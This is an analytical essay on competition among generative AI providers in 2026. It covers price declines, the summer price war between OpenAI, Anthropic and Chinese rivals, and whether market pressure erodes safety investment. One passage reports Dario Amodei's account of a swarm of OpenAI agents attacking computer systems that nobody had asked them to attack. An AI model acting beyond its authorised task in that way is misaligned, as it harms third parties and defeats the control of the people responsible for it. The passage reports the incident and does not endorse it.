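# Competition among generative AI providers and its effects on prices and safety investment

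## The claim and the market it concerns

Generative AI models are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text or images and produce new text or images on request. Providers are the companies that develop these models or sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Meta. Several Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, compete with them, often at lower prices. Most rules for providers are new or voluntary, so providers largely decide for themselves how much to spend on preventing harm.

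A common argument holds that competition among generative AI providers will reduce both prices and spending on safety. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed about safety spending on 15 September 2026, arguing that competition and legal liability for harm together give every company enough reason to make its models safe.

### Who sells what

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time. Training one takes so much computing power that few companies attempt it. Most of them keep the model's parameters (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) on their own computers and sell access. Others publish the parameters, which makes the model open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run or alter it. The market has three kinds of seller, though one company is often more than one kind.

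| Seller | What it offers | How it earns money | Safeguards in its hands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic | Access to models that it trained | Fees per token or per image, subscriptions, advertising | Training, testing before release, filters, monitoring |
| Host of open-weight models, such as Together AI | Computing time on models that others published | Fees per token, per image or per hour of chip use | Filters and monitoring |
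| Product builder, such as the maker of a coding assistant or image editor | An application that runs on a rented model | Subscriptions, usage fees, advertising | Its own filters and terms of use |

Providers price most model use by the token, a unit of text equal to roughly three quarters of a word. At $10 per million tokens, a 750-word answer costs about one cent. What subscribers pay depends less on how much they use, and users of services funded by advertising pay nothing. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta, which relies on advertising, wants to give everyone "free or affordable access" and use an auction to set what users of the paid versions pay for computing power. How a provider earns its money affects how much it loses when an unhappy user leaves. It loses a fee when a business customer leaves, but when a user of a free service leaves, it loses only some attention that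 it would have sold to advertisers.

Companies that build products on a rented AI model are customers too. If the model insults a shopper or leaks a file, the builder bears the damage first. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a formal model of this supply chain, starts from builders' demand for safer models, which lets the provider charge them more for a safer one.

### Price, cost and margin

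The list price is the published price per token, image or month. The cost of a single answer is mainly the computing power and electricity used to produce it. Margin is the price minus the cost, usually stated as a share of the price.

Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 to produce them, leaving a margin of $6. A year later it charges $4 and spends $2, leaving a margin of $2. The price has fallen by $6, of which $2 comes from cheaper computing and $4 from the thinner margin. Competition acts most directly on the margin, but it also pushes providers to look for cheaper ways to run their models, so it may account for some of the other $2 as well. This year's $4 model is also usually better than last year's $10 one, so a fairer measure is price at fixed quality, the lowest price at which a buyer can get a given level of performance on a given date.

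Research, training and testing cost about the same whether a model serves a thousand customers or a hundred million. The margin on tokens has to cover these fixed costs. If it does not, the provider profits on each answer but loses money overall, and investors make up the difference.

### What safety investment consists of

Safety investment is the money, computing power and staff time that a provider spends on safeguards and safety research, along with the delays it accepts for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts, lists the main measures. Before release, developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, train a model to refuse harmful requests, pay outsiders for the faults they find, and run red-teaming exercises, in which people or programs attack the model to expose its weaknesses. After release,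 they can filter inputs and outputs and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. Many also publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks the company tests for and what it will do at each risk level. Under the Meta framework in the report, for example, the company does not release a model that reaches the "high" level.

These items affect a provider's finances in different ways. A filter uses extra computing for every answer, which raises the cost per token, so a price war would put direct pressure on it. Testing is a fixed cost, and the largest part may be the sales lost during the weeks it takes. Refusals drive away some customers who wanted an answer. A provider under pressure could therefore keep one item and cut another, which makes a single figure for "safety spending" a poor guide. Higher spending also may not make a provider safer, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026*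 finds only limited evidence on how well current risk management works in practice.

### Two claims, and what would test them

The common argument combines two claims, that competition lowers prices and that it lowers safety investment. One can be true without the other. For example, prices could fall without a cut in safety investment if buyers insisted on models that were both cheap and safe, or if investors funded both low prices and careful testing.

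A provider is under market pressure when it can win customers, revenue and investors from rivals or lose them to rivals. The effect of this pressure is hard to isolate because other factors also influenced prices and safety spending over the same years. Better chips and more efficient models would have lowered costs under a monopoly too. Investors' money lets a provider sell below cost for a while, so a low price may reflect investors' patience more than any lasting effect of competition. New laws require some of the testing that companies used to do by choice. Some founders also care about safety for its own sake and would presumably spend on it even if no customer asked.

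The claim concerns the difference between what a provider does under competition and what it would have done without it. A company may double its safety budget in a year and still spend less than it would have without a close rival. It is just as possible that a monopolist, with no risk of losing customers to a rival, would have spent less than the company did.

The ideal comparison would change only the strength of a provider's rivals while holding its technology, funding, laws and leadership constant. Nobody can run that experiment, but there are partial substitutes. Several hosts often sell the same open-weight model at identical quality, so researchers can track how its price changes as new hosts arrive. This comparison is imperfect because popular models attract more hosts. For safety, researchers could study a company after a rival's unexpected release and compare how long it tests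 the products threatened by that release with how long it tests its other products.

The second comparison needs figures that companies mostly do not publish. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) stated that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. Its concern, based on economic principles and studies from other fields, was that markets with high fixed costs, low costs per extra customer and products that gain value as more people use them tend to discourage safety spending.

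### Zuckerberg's argument

In a short post on the social network X, Zuckerberg (2026) argued that labs have a commercial reason to align their models, because people will not want agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) that are misaligned with them and fail to do what they ask. He expects trust and alignment to become the capabilities that most distinguish one model from another, and any lab that neglects them to fall behind. He adds that liability gives labs a second reason to prevent harm, because a lab whose model causes harm faces large claims.

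He concludes from these two incentives that every lab has both the reason and the ability to train at a safe pace without waiting for anyone else. He cites Meta's delay of its Muse agent as an example. He writes that labs can also hire independent evaluators on their own and devote most of their computing power to serving users instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

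Much of this is plausible for harms that the customer experiences. Someone whose agent orders the wrong goods or deletes the wrong folder finds out quickly and can switch. Rare failures are harder to take into account when choosing a provider, because a user can learn almost nothing from a thousand satisfactory sessions about a fault that appears once in a million. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) states that, in general, companies have an incentive to under-invest in preventing safety failures when consumers cannot learn how likely those failures are or how much harm they would do.

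Zuckerberg's use of "aligned" also covers only alignment with the person who uses the agent. An agent that writes convincing letters for a fraudster is aligned in that sense, but the people who receive the letters did not choose it.

### The externality argument

The opposing argument begins with that gap. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes AI risk partly as a market failure of this kind. Its reasoning is set out below, with one step filled in from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI risks.

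1. Many of the people whom AI systems harm are not customers. When someone uses a model to make a sexual image of a woman without her consent, she bears the cost and the provider's accounts do not show it.
2. Such harms are often diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, so little of the cost comes back to the provider as lost sales or damages.
3. Testing takes time. A provider that holds back a release in order to test more risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor.
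4. When one company cuts its testing to release sooner, its expected position improves and its rivals' positions worsen, so they come under pressure to cut testing as well.

The result is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts its safety investment because rivals do or might. They all end up testing less, and none gains a lasting lead.

Competition plays a part only in the third step. A monopolist would ignore the woman in the first step just as readily, since she is not its customer either. Evidence that AI harms third parties therefore supports rules of some kind, but it cannot show that competition makes the harm worse. Showing that requires evidence that providers cut testing time to gain market share, and the 2026 report argues this point mostly from incentives.

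Zuckerberg's answer to the first two steps has to be liability, since people outside the sale can seek compensation through lawsuits. David Sacks, an adviser on AI to President Trump, made the point more bluntly to those who want regulators to approve models: "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability." Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes his post. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expresses less confidence that liability is enough. A victim may be unable to trace a harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Responsibility is also spread across the developer, the builder of the application, the business that deploys it and the user, and each can blame the others.

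Meta has faced real liability for its products, but it came late. In New Mexico, a jury found that the company had misled users about the safety of its social platforms and had enabled the sexual exploitation of young people. According to Tech Policy Press, the company incurred a $375 million penalty, and in August 2026 a judge ordered it to pay a further $567 million into a fund to address the harm. *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a blog commentary, reports that Meta told investors it would spend $130 to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026. Together, the two sums are less than 1% of that amount. These are social media cases, and a court may treat AI models differently, but a penalty on that scale would not obviously outweigh the benefit of a few months' lead.

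Liability is also limited for the largest harms because a company cannot pay more than it owns. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so there was little to claim in damages. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A claim that large would bankrupt most providers before most victims were compensated.

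### Who argues for what, and what they sell

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, holds the view closest to Zuckerberg's. He said at a conference on 15 September that a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, and that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe*, reports that Huang called the choice between speed and safety a false one. Huang has an interest in this view because most providers train and run their models on Nvidia's chips, and an industry that trains more models buys more chips.

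Meta's interest is more complicated. The company joined the leading AI developers late and at great expense. *The Future is for Everyone Meta* reports that its costs grew 55% in a single quarter and its operating margin (profit after all running costs, as a share of revenue) fell from 43% to 31%. If all providers slowed down, Meta would still be paying for computers while it waited to catch up. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees with Zuckerberg about the value of openly shared models. But he told Fortune (2026) that if everyone used Meta's designs, only Meta would benefit, whether or not the designs were open.

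Supporters of common rules disagree about how much to leave to companies. Amodei goes furthest among the heads of the large labs. In June 2026 he called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. His September essay proposed starting with outside evaluators who have employee-like access inside every frontier company. The next step would be common safety standards and limits on the pace of development among companies in democratic countries, followed by coordination with authoritarian governments.

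In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how competition can also produce a race to the top, in which companies raise their safety investment to match or beat their rivals. In his main example, from hiring, he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and the media, but he still calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". This is one executive's account of his own strategy, and it concerns a shortage of talented staff more than the buyer preferences on which Zuckerberg's argument depends.

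Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Amodei's September proposal, as did Elon Musk. Altman said that safety and monitoring should come before new capabilities. He also granted that people have reason to worry that competitive pressure will keep AI companies from acting on this, according to 凤凰网's *扎克伯格加入AI安全论战* (2026), a Chinese news report. His admission counts against the view that each lab has reason enough to act alone. Lawfare quotes a similar statement from a market-leading developer, which expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did so too. Such statements are easy to make, since the condition may never be met, but they are what one would expect if concern for market share were keeping companies from putting safety first.

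Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, wants companies to meet binding safety standards before they release a product. The institute sells no models, so it has no market share to protect. In a 2023 open letter, it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

Anthropic and OpenAI could both benefit commercially from a slowdown that binds all companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down. Such a slowdown would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead. For OpenAI, which Karpf describes as losing ground to Anthropic, it would mean that the leader slows as well. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes the stronger charge of regulatory capture, in which established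 companies shape rules that newcomers cannot afford to meet. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the same executives gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect. He adds that in a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe at 10% or higher. His reply is convincing about the executives' sincerity, but a rule they sincerely support could still shut out competitors.

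Kobe Yank-Jacobs gave the most direct answer to Zuckerberg in November 2026, in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, an essay in the magazine *The Argument*. Part of the essay is about character. Yank-Jacobs writes that Altman and Amodei spent the 2010s worrying in public about runaway AI, while Zuckerberg built social platforms with little apparent thought for their consequences. He says the AI safety statement that Zuckerberg drafted for a White House signing in September is toothless. He also finds it odd that Zuckerberg praises decentralised power while heading one of the five companies that own two thirds of the world's AI computing power.

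Yank-Jacobs argues that Meta's views on safety hardly mattered to its rivals while it lagged behind, but that it is now strong enough to put pressure on them. Since September it has released a popular personal assistant and a model that ranks among the most capable. Anthropic's strategy depends on making safety a standard that competitors have to match, and it could fail if a large rival gains customers by putting speed and scale ahead of safeguards. This is the fourth step of the externality argument applied to Meta, and it holds only if Meta spends less on safeguards than its rivals do and customers reward that or at least do not mind. If Zuckerberg is right about customers, a careless Meta would lose them, and competition would favor stronger safeguards.

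## Price records: how far prices have fallen and how much competition explains

Providers publish their prices, so prices are easier to study than whether customers would leave a careless provider. The price of text models has fallen steeply since 2020. Estimates of the decline range from about 5-fold to 900-fold a year, mainly because researchers have measured different things over different periods.

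### Three measures of price

The price of a fixed level of quality drops whenever a small new model matches a large old one. The list price of the best model is the price of a product that keeps changing. The cost of a task is the token price multiplied by the number of tokens the task uses. That number has grown a great deal because reasoning models write long intermediate steps before they answer, and agents reread files and earlier steps many times.

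A company can spend more per task even as token prices fall. Suppose it pays $10 per million tokens to have a model answer questions about its software, and each answer takes 20,000 tokens and costs 20 cents. A year later tokens cost $1 per million, so the same answer would cost 2 cents. But the company now has an agent search the code, run tests and check its own fix. That job takes a million tokens and costs $1, five times what the company used to pay for an answer.

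Something similar has happened at the top of the market. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running the best available model on three benchmarks (standard tests of ability) rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the price of any given score fell. It can also happen between versions of one product. Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at identical token prices, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*. Token use sometimes falls instead. The earlier Opus 4.5 matched the smaller Sonnet 4.5 on a coding benchmark with 76% fewer output tokens, according to Anthropic figures reported in *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*.

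### The main price series

The largest estimates of price decline come from Epoch AI, a research group. It chose performance levels on each of six benchmarks, such as GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions. For each level, it listed each model that became the cheapest to reach it, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the models' prices. The cheapest model at GPT-4's level on the science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024, and the fitted decline is 40-fold a year. Across all the levels, the decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

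The top of that range deserves little weight. Epoch AI accepted trends with as few as four data points, and some of the steep ones cover less than a year. The price of matching GPT-4o on one set of mathematics problems fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 seven months later, a 62-fold drop that is equivalent to roughly 1,200-fold a year. The fitted line, which also uses the prices in between, gives about 500-fold a year. The data also stop in February 2025 and leave out reasoning models, whose price per token would be misleading because they use so many more tokens.

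Gundlach and colleagues dealt with that problem by pricing the whole test. They multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price at which any host sold it, for April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × (score) + c × (time),

where the score enters as log-odds and c gives the yearly change in cost for a model of unchanged ability. In their main sample they kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on science questions and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. The 90% confidence intervals are wide, at 2.4 to 11.5 and 5.3 to 25.9. For software engineering the estimate is 4.7-fold from only 13 data points, and its interval includes no fall at all.

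This series is the more reliable of the two for measuring what buyers pay for a result, because it counts the tokens used as well as their price. According to the paper, that partly explains the gap with earlier estimates, as do the later period and the much larger number of models. The pace of decline also varied with performance, from 31-fold a year in the highest band of science scores to 1.7-fold in the lowest.

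*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) covers the longest period. It reports a 600-fold fall in price, from $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Du sorted 60 milestone prices into three tiers and estimated how long each tier took to halve in price: 1.10 years for cheap models, 1.55 years for the middle tier and 3.59 years for flagships. The fitted curve for flagships explains only 3% of the variation, so their prices have no real trend.

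The headline 600-fold fall in 56 months means that the price halved every six months, about twice as fast as in Du's fastest tier. The headline rate is faster because it compares the best model of 2020 with a budget model of 2025. Du also defines the tiers by price, so a model that gets much cheaper leaves its tier, which hides part of the fall. His definition puts GPT-4 among the flagships, yet his example of the middle tier's decline begins with GPT-4 at $30. The half-lives are rough descriptions, since each tier has 12 to 25 prices and the curves explain at most 31% of the variation.

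The lack of a trend in flagship prices is more believable, because it is visible in the list prices without any statistics. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in 2023, $15 for its reasoning model o1 in 2024 and $75 for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. In September 2026 its GPT-6 Astra cost $10, the same as Anthropic's flagship. Providers keep releasing better flagships, and they set a new price for each one.

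The prices customers actually paid have moved less than any of these series. Bay Area Science's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* is the abstract of a talk on data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers reach many models through one account. It reports that prices weighted by use stayed roughly flat while the price per unit of ability fell. Buyers spent the savings on better models. In the journal version of the same research, quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the median ability score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

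YipitData, which sells market data to investors, published a more recent record in *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026). The average price paid per token fell 39% in the second half of 2025 but only 6% from January to May 2026. In those months, developers on OpenRouter kept moving to cheaper models, while large companies that buy through cloud services sent a growing share of their work to the most expensive ones.

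All of these series cover text models and exclude image generation. Sellers usually charge for images by the picture, and a fixed level of quality is harder to define because a picture has no right answer to score. Claims that competition has made images cheaper therefore rest on individual price lists, which can't be used to tell whether a lower price reflects a smaller or worse picture.

### Splitting the fall into causes

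A price cut leaves a provider with less money for safety testing and research only if it reduces the provider's margin.

Gundlach and colleagues made the most careful attempt at a split. They reasoned that anyone can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it, and its decline should mostly reflect better technology. They subtracted the improvement in chips, which lowers the cost of a given amount of computing by about 30% a year, and called the rest algorithmic progress. Any faster decline once closed models are included they attributed, with some hedging, to competition squeezing margins. In multiplied factors, their estimates give:

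| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | Chips | Algorithms | Competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions | 5.3-fold | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

On a logarithmic scale, where such factors add up, competition accounts for about 9% of the fall in the first row and 37% in the second. The intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap on both benchmarks, so the data are compatible with no effect of competition, and also with a much larger one. Applying the same division to every model in the science data, including those that an earlier model had beaten, attributes about 85% of the fall to competition. That result also implies that algorithms got worse, which is hard to believe, and suggests that the method depends heavily on which models are included.

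The central assumption could fail in either direction. If new hosts reduced the margins on open-weight models, the method would count some competition as technology. If a closed provider found better engineering than the open-weight developers, the method would count that as competition. The clearest sign of a margin effect is in the middle band of science scores, where closed-model prices dropped suddenly and open-weight prices did not follow.

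Du's split is less useful because it assigns about −1% of the fall to chips and 104% to a residual, the part the calculation left unexplained. Du interprets the residual as innovation in software and model design, but it would also include any fall in profit margins. Epoch AI did not model causes. It said that shrinking margins might explain part of the fall, but that it had found no clear evidence of this.

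### The price war of 2026

The price cuts of summer and autumn 2026 can be examined more closely because their dates and stated reasons are known. The timeline below comes mostly from Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, with input (text sent to the model) listed before output (text it generates).

| Date | Change | Earlier move by a rival |
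| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 / $6 to $0.20 / $1.20, and Terra by 20% | DeepSeek V4 Flash on sale since April at $0.14 / $0.28 |
| 10 August | Anthropic drops a planned price rise and keeps Sonnet 5 at $2 / $10 | Luna cut 11 days before |
| 21 August | OpenAI discounts GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 / $30 to $4 / $20 for three months | Anthropic's Opus 5 launched at $5 / $25 on 24 July |
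| 22 September | Anthropic launches Opus 5.5 at $4 / $20; OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol at $2 / $10 and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 / $0.50 | Within hours of each other |
| 29 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol and halves its price for rereading stored text | Opus 5.5, a week before, with the same ratio of rereading price to input price |

In June, before any of this, the *Wall Street Journal* reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI was considering price cuts ahead of a possible cut by Anthropic, according to Bonggolto's *OpenAI could cut ChatGPT prices to win you over from Claude* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI may cut prices before Anthropic does, report says* (2026) adds that the aim was to win back momentum with business customers.

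When the cuts came, OpenAI gave a different reason, saying that it had made its systems more efficient and was passing the gains on. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports figures for two of the gains, a 20% reduction in the cost of serving the model and an increase of more than 15% in the efficiency of generating tokens. If the two do not overlap, they lower the cost of a token by about 30%. That would more than cover the 20% cut to Terra's price, but it is far less than the 80% cut to Luna's. For Luna to remain profitable at 20 cents after a 30% saving, it must have cost less than 29 cents to serve when it sold for a dollar. So either OpenAI started with a margin above 70% and gave up a large part of it, or it now sells Luna at a loss, or it made other savings that it did not quantify.

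The three GPT-5.6 models allow a rough natural comparison because one company runs them all, so a general gain in efficiency should have lowered their prices by similar proportions. OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80%, Terra by 20% and Sol, the most capable, not at all. Luna has the cheapest rivals. eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts* names Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the Chinese start-ups, and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also points to pressure from Chinese open-weight models. Woolf observes that without the cut, Luna would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on the chart of quality against cost per task that OpenAI published with the announcement. Some of the cost savings may have been specific to small models, but the pattern fits competition much better than it fits falling costs.

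Luna's later price is also consistent with competition. Before the July price cut, Luna cost about 13 times DeepSeek V4 Flash's launch price, counting three input tokens for each output token as Epoch AI does. The cut lowered this to 2.6 times, and GPT-6 Luna launched in September at 1.1 times. Prices of close substitutes tend to converge like this when buyers can switch easily, and developers can often switch models by changing one line of code.

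Sol's first price cut came three weeks after Luna's and was a three-month promotion. A saving in computing costs would not end when the promotion did, so competition for customers is the more likely motive.

Anthropic's decision on Sonnet 5 is also useful because the company had announced what it would otherwise do. It launched the model in June at a price it described as temporary, with an increase due to follow. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, connects the reversal of this plan to Chinese competitors such as GLM-5.2, a Zhipu AI model that costs $4.40 per million output tokens against Sonnet's $10. However, sellers sometimes call a price temporary when they expect to keep it. Users had also given Sonnet 5 mixed reviews, and it is hard to raise the price of a disappointing model with or without Chinese rivals.

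It is harder to tell how much competition affected the prices of the September releases. The launches were only hours apart, too close for either company to have trained its model in response to the other's, although either could have changed its price that morning. Both companies credited efficiency, with Anthropic stating that Opus 5.5 takes less computing to serve than Opus 5 and OpenAI citing better inference (the running of a trained model) and better caching. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, who describes a price war that is "driving down their ability to profit".

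Caching has become a large part of what customers pay. An agent rereads its whole conversation at every step, and the provider stores that text and charges a lower rate for rereading it. On 1 September Anthropic kept its flagship at $10 / $50 and cut the rereading price by 75%, so a comparison of list prices would show no change. Woolf estimates that rereading makes up 96 to 99% of spending on coding agents, and that the cut therefore lowered bills by 70 to 75%. That estimate looks too high given the prices of Opus 5.5. Its input and output prices are 20% below those of Opus 5 and its rereading price is 60% lower, and Anthropic estimates that it costs 40% less to run. Those figures agree only if rereading is about half the bill, or less if the newer model also uses fewer tokens. If rereading is half the bill, the flagship's cut would have saved customers a little under 40%.

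Subscription prices moved less uniformly. Google cut its entry-level plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June, having earlier cut its top plan from $250 to $200 a month, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). The entry-level cut came before the summer's cuts to token prices and brought price competition that had begun in emerging markets to the United States. In the same weeks, Meta started testing paid plans, from $7.99 to $19.99 a month, for a service that had always been free. A monthly fee is also a poor measure of price, because a provider can change how much use a plan allows without changing the fee.

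The timing of changes in the prices people paid is some of the better evidence that the price war mattered. YipitData found that prices were almost flat in the first five months of 2026. Woolf reports data from Vercel, a company that routes developers' requests to different models, showing that the cost per token fell to 43% of its April level by October. Engineers were presumably making models more efficient in both periods, so efficiency alone may not explain the difference. However, the two datasets cover different customers, and Vercel's developers switch readily between models. Those developers' total spending rose even though the cost per token fell.

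### What studies of entry and demand add

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used OpenRouter's records to estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand is just above one, meaning that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10%. A seller that cuts its price therefore gains almost no revenue but has more tokens to serve, so its profit falls. An 80% cut then makes sense only if the seller is considering the longer term, for instance because it expects that customers who leave won't return.

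*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace, gives a very different figure, with a 10% lower price associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. It compares expensive models with cheap ones at a point in time. Better models cost more and attract more use, which weakens the measured link between lower prices and higher use, so the figure is not a forecast of what happens when one provider changes its price.

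Entry should have the most effect among open-weight models, which Demirer and colleagues found cost about 90% less than closed models of equal ability. Yet the open-weight share of tokens stayed below 30%, according to the same study, as quoted by whoisnnamdi in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Closed providers could not have kept such a premium if the products were interchangeable, so buyers evidently pay for things that benchmarks miss, such as reliability or trust in the vendor. Fradkin (2025) had reached a similar view from earlier data in *Demand for LLMs*. He found that some new models took customers from rivals while others mainly brought in new use, which suggested to him that providers could keep some pricing power.

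The premium has since become harder to sustain. By August 2026, Liu reports, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese. Users still spent more on American models, and Chinese models led in spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories. OpenRouter's users are more sensitive to price than most, so these shares probably overstate the shift in the market as a whole. However, Stenlund (2026), in *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic*, describes DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, gaining ground among companies in the United States and Europe.

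A cheap rival can also lower prices without taking many customers. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a credible alternative limits what a closed provider can charge, because its customers could leave. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price. If this is right, market shares understate the effect of open-weight models on prices.

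Du tried to date when competition took over as the main cause of falling prices. A statistical test for a change in the price trend pointed to May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 entered the market at $0.14 per million tokens and OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5, a sixth of GPT-4's original price. The reported p-value of 0.005 overstates the significance, because Du tested many dates and kept the one with the strongest result. With the usual correction for such a search, the test statistic would have to reach about 5.9 to be significant at the 5% level, and it was 5.7. Even a firm date would not identify the cause, because a rival entered and OpenAI released a more efficient model in the same month.

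His other example is more persuasive. OpenAI sold o1, its first full reasoning model, at $15 per million input tokens, and a few months later DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, at $0.55. Du infers that o1's price reflected market power, since no company could profitably offer reasoning so cheaply if it were inherently expensive. This assumes that DeepSeek made a profit at that price and that R1 cost about as much to run as o1. DeepSeek might have sold at a loss or built a more efficient model. But R1's price was 96% lower, a gap large enough that market power could explain part of it even if both of those contributed substantially.

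These studies show that many buyers can switch, that some do, and that sellers were charging premiums they could lose. None of the studies isolates how a provider's price responds to a new rival when the provider's own costs stay the same.

### Subsidy and scarce computing power

Investors' money may also keep prices low. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, described a market close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of producing one more unit. They noted some signs of selling below cost but warned that this is hard to establish in a young industry with high fixed costs and uncertain demand.

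Flat-rate plans are the most visible candidate for pricing below cost. PYMNTS cites an estimate that a heavy user of Anthropic's $200 monthly coding plan can consume $600 to $1,500 worth of computing, valued at Anthropic's own token prices, which include a margin. If that margin were 60%, the same use would cost Anthropic $240 to $600. Anthropic would still lose money on that user, but less, and subscribers who use little would offset part of the loss.

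The case that prices are subsidized is weaker for token prices. Independent hosts sell open-weight models that they did not train, and they have no flagship model or chatbot to promote by selling at a loss. Du found several such models priced at a few cents per million tokens. These prices make it plausible that a small, efficient model can cover its running costs at Luna's new price, but they don't show what the model cost to train.

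A shortage of chips, by contrast, can keep prices up whatever rivals do. A provider whose computers are already full gains nothing by cutting prices to attract customers. The flat prices of early 2026 fit this explanation. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May, according to YipitData, and a company growing that fast has little reason to discount. OpenAI now sells a faster version of Sol at twice the standard price, and Axios reports that both it and Anthropic have adjusted their usage limits as agents consume more tokens. When Anthropic cut its price in September, it also raised those limits, as one would expect if a more efficient model had freed some of its computers.

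The 2026 price cuts probably required both efficiency gains, which gave providers room to cut, and competition, which pressured them to do so. Competition seems to have determined which models got cheaper, when, and how much of the savings reached customers. Over the period since 2020 as a whole, better algorithms look like the largest single cause of falling prices, and competition has added an amount that nobody has measured well. Some of the algorithmic progress may itself be a result of competition.

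### Whether low prices can last

The price cuts that come from better chips and algorithms should last, because providers will still know how to run models efficiently, but those that come from thinner margins could reverse. Stenlund reports that investors want proof that spending on AI can become profitable, and Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) made the same point in October about OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned share sales. Providers that try to restore their margins may also consider spending less on filters, whose cost takes up a larger share of the price as prices fall.

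Price wars usually end when the market becomes concentrated. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares in per cent, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. Du estimates that the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. He had no sales volumes and inferred the shares from other indicators, so the exact values mean little, but other accounts also describe a decline in concentration. Korinek and Vipra found that one model had a clear lead in September 2023 and that 16 developers had passed it by November 2024. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI cut the price of its output by 92% in less than 20 months.

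They nevertheless expected forces that could push the market back towards a few sellers. The provider with the most customers can spread the fixed cost of training across more of them, and a price war strengthens this advantage. If prices settle near the cost of running a model, nobody earns back the cost of training one, and only companies with another source of income, such as Google and Meta with their advertising, can carry on. Smaller developers would have to find a specialty, merge or stop training frontier models. The survivors could then raise prices, or cut them more slowly than their costs fall.

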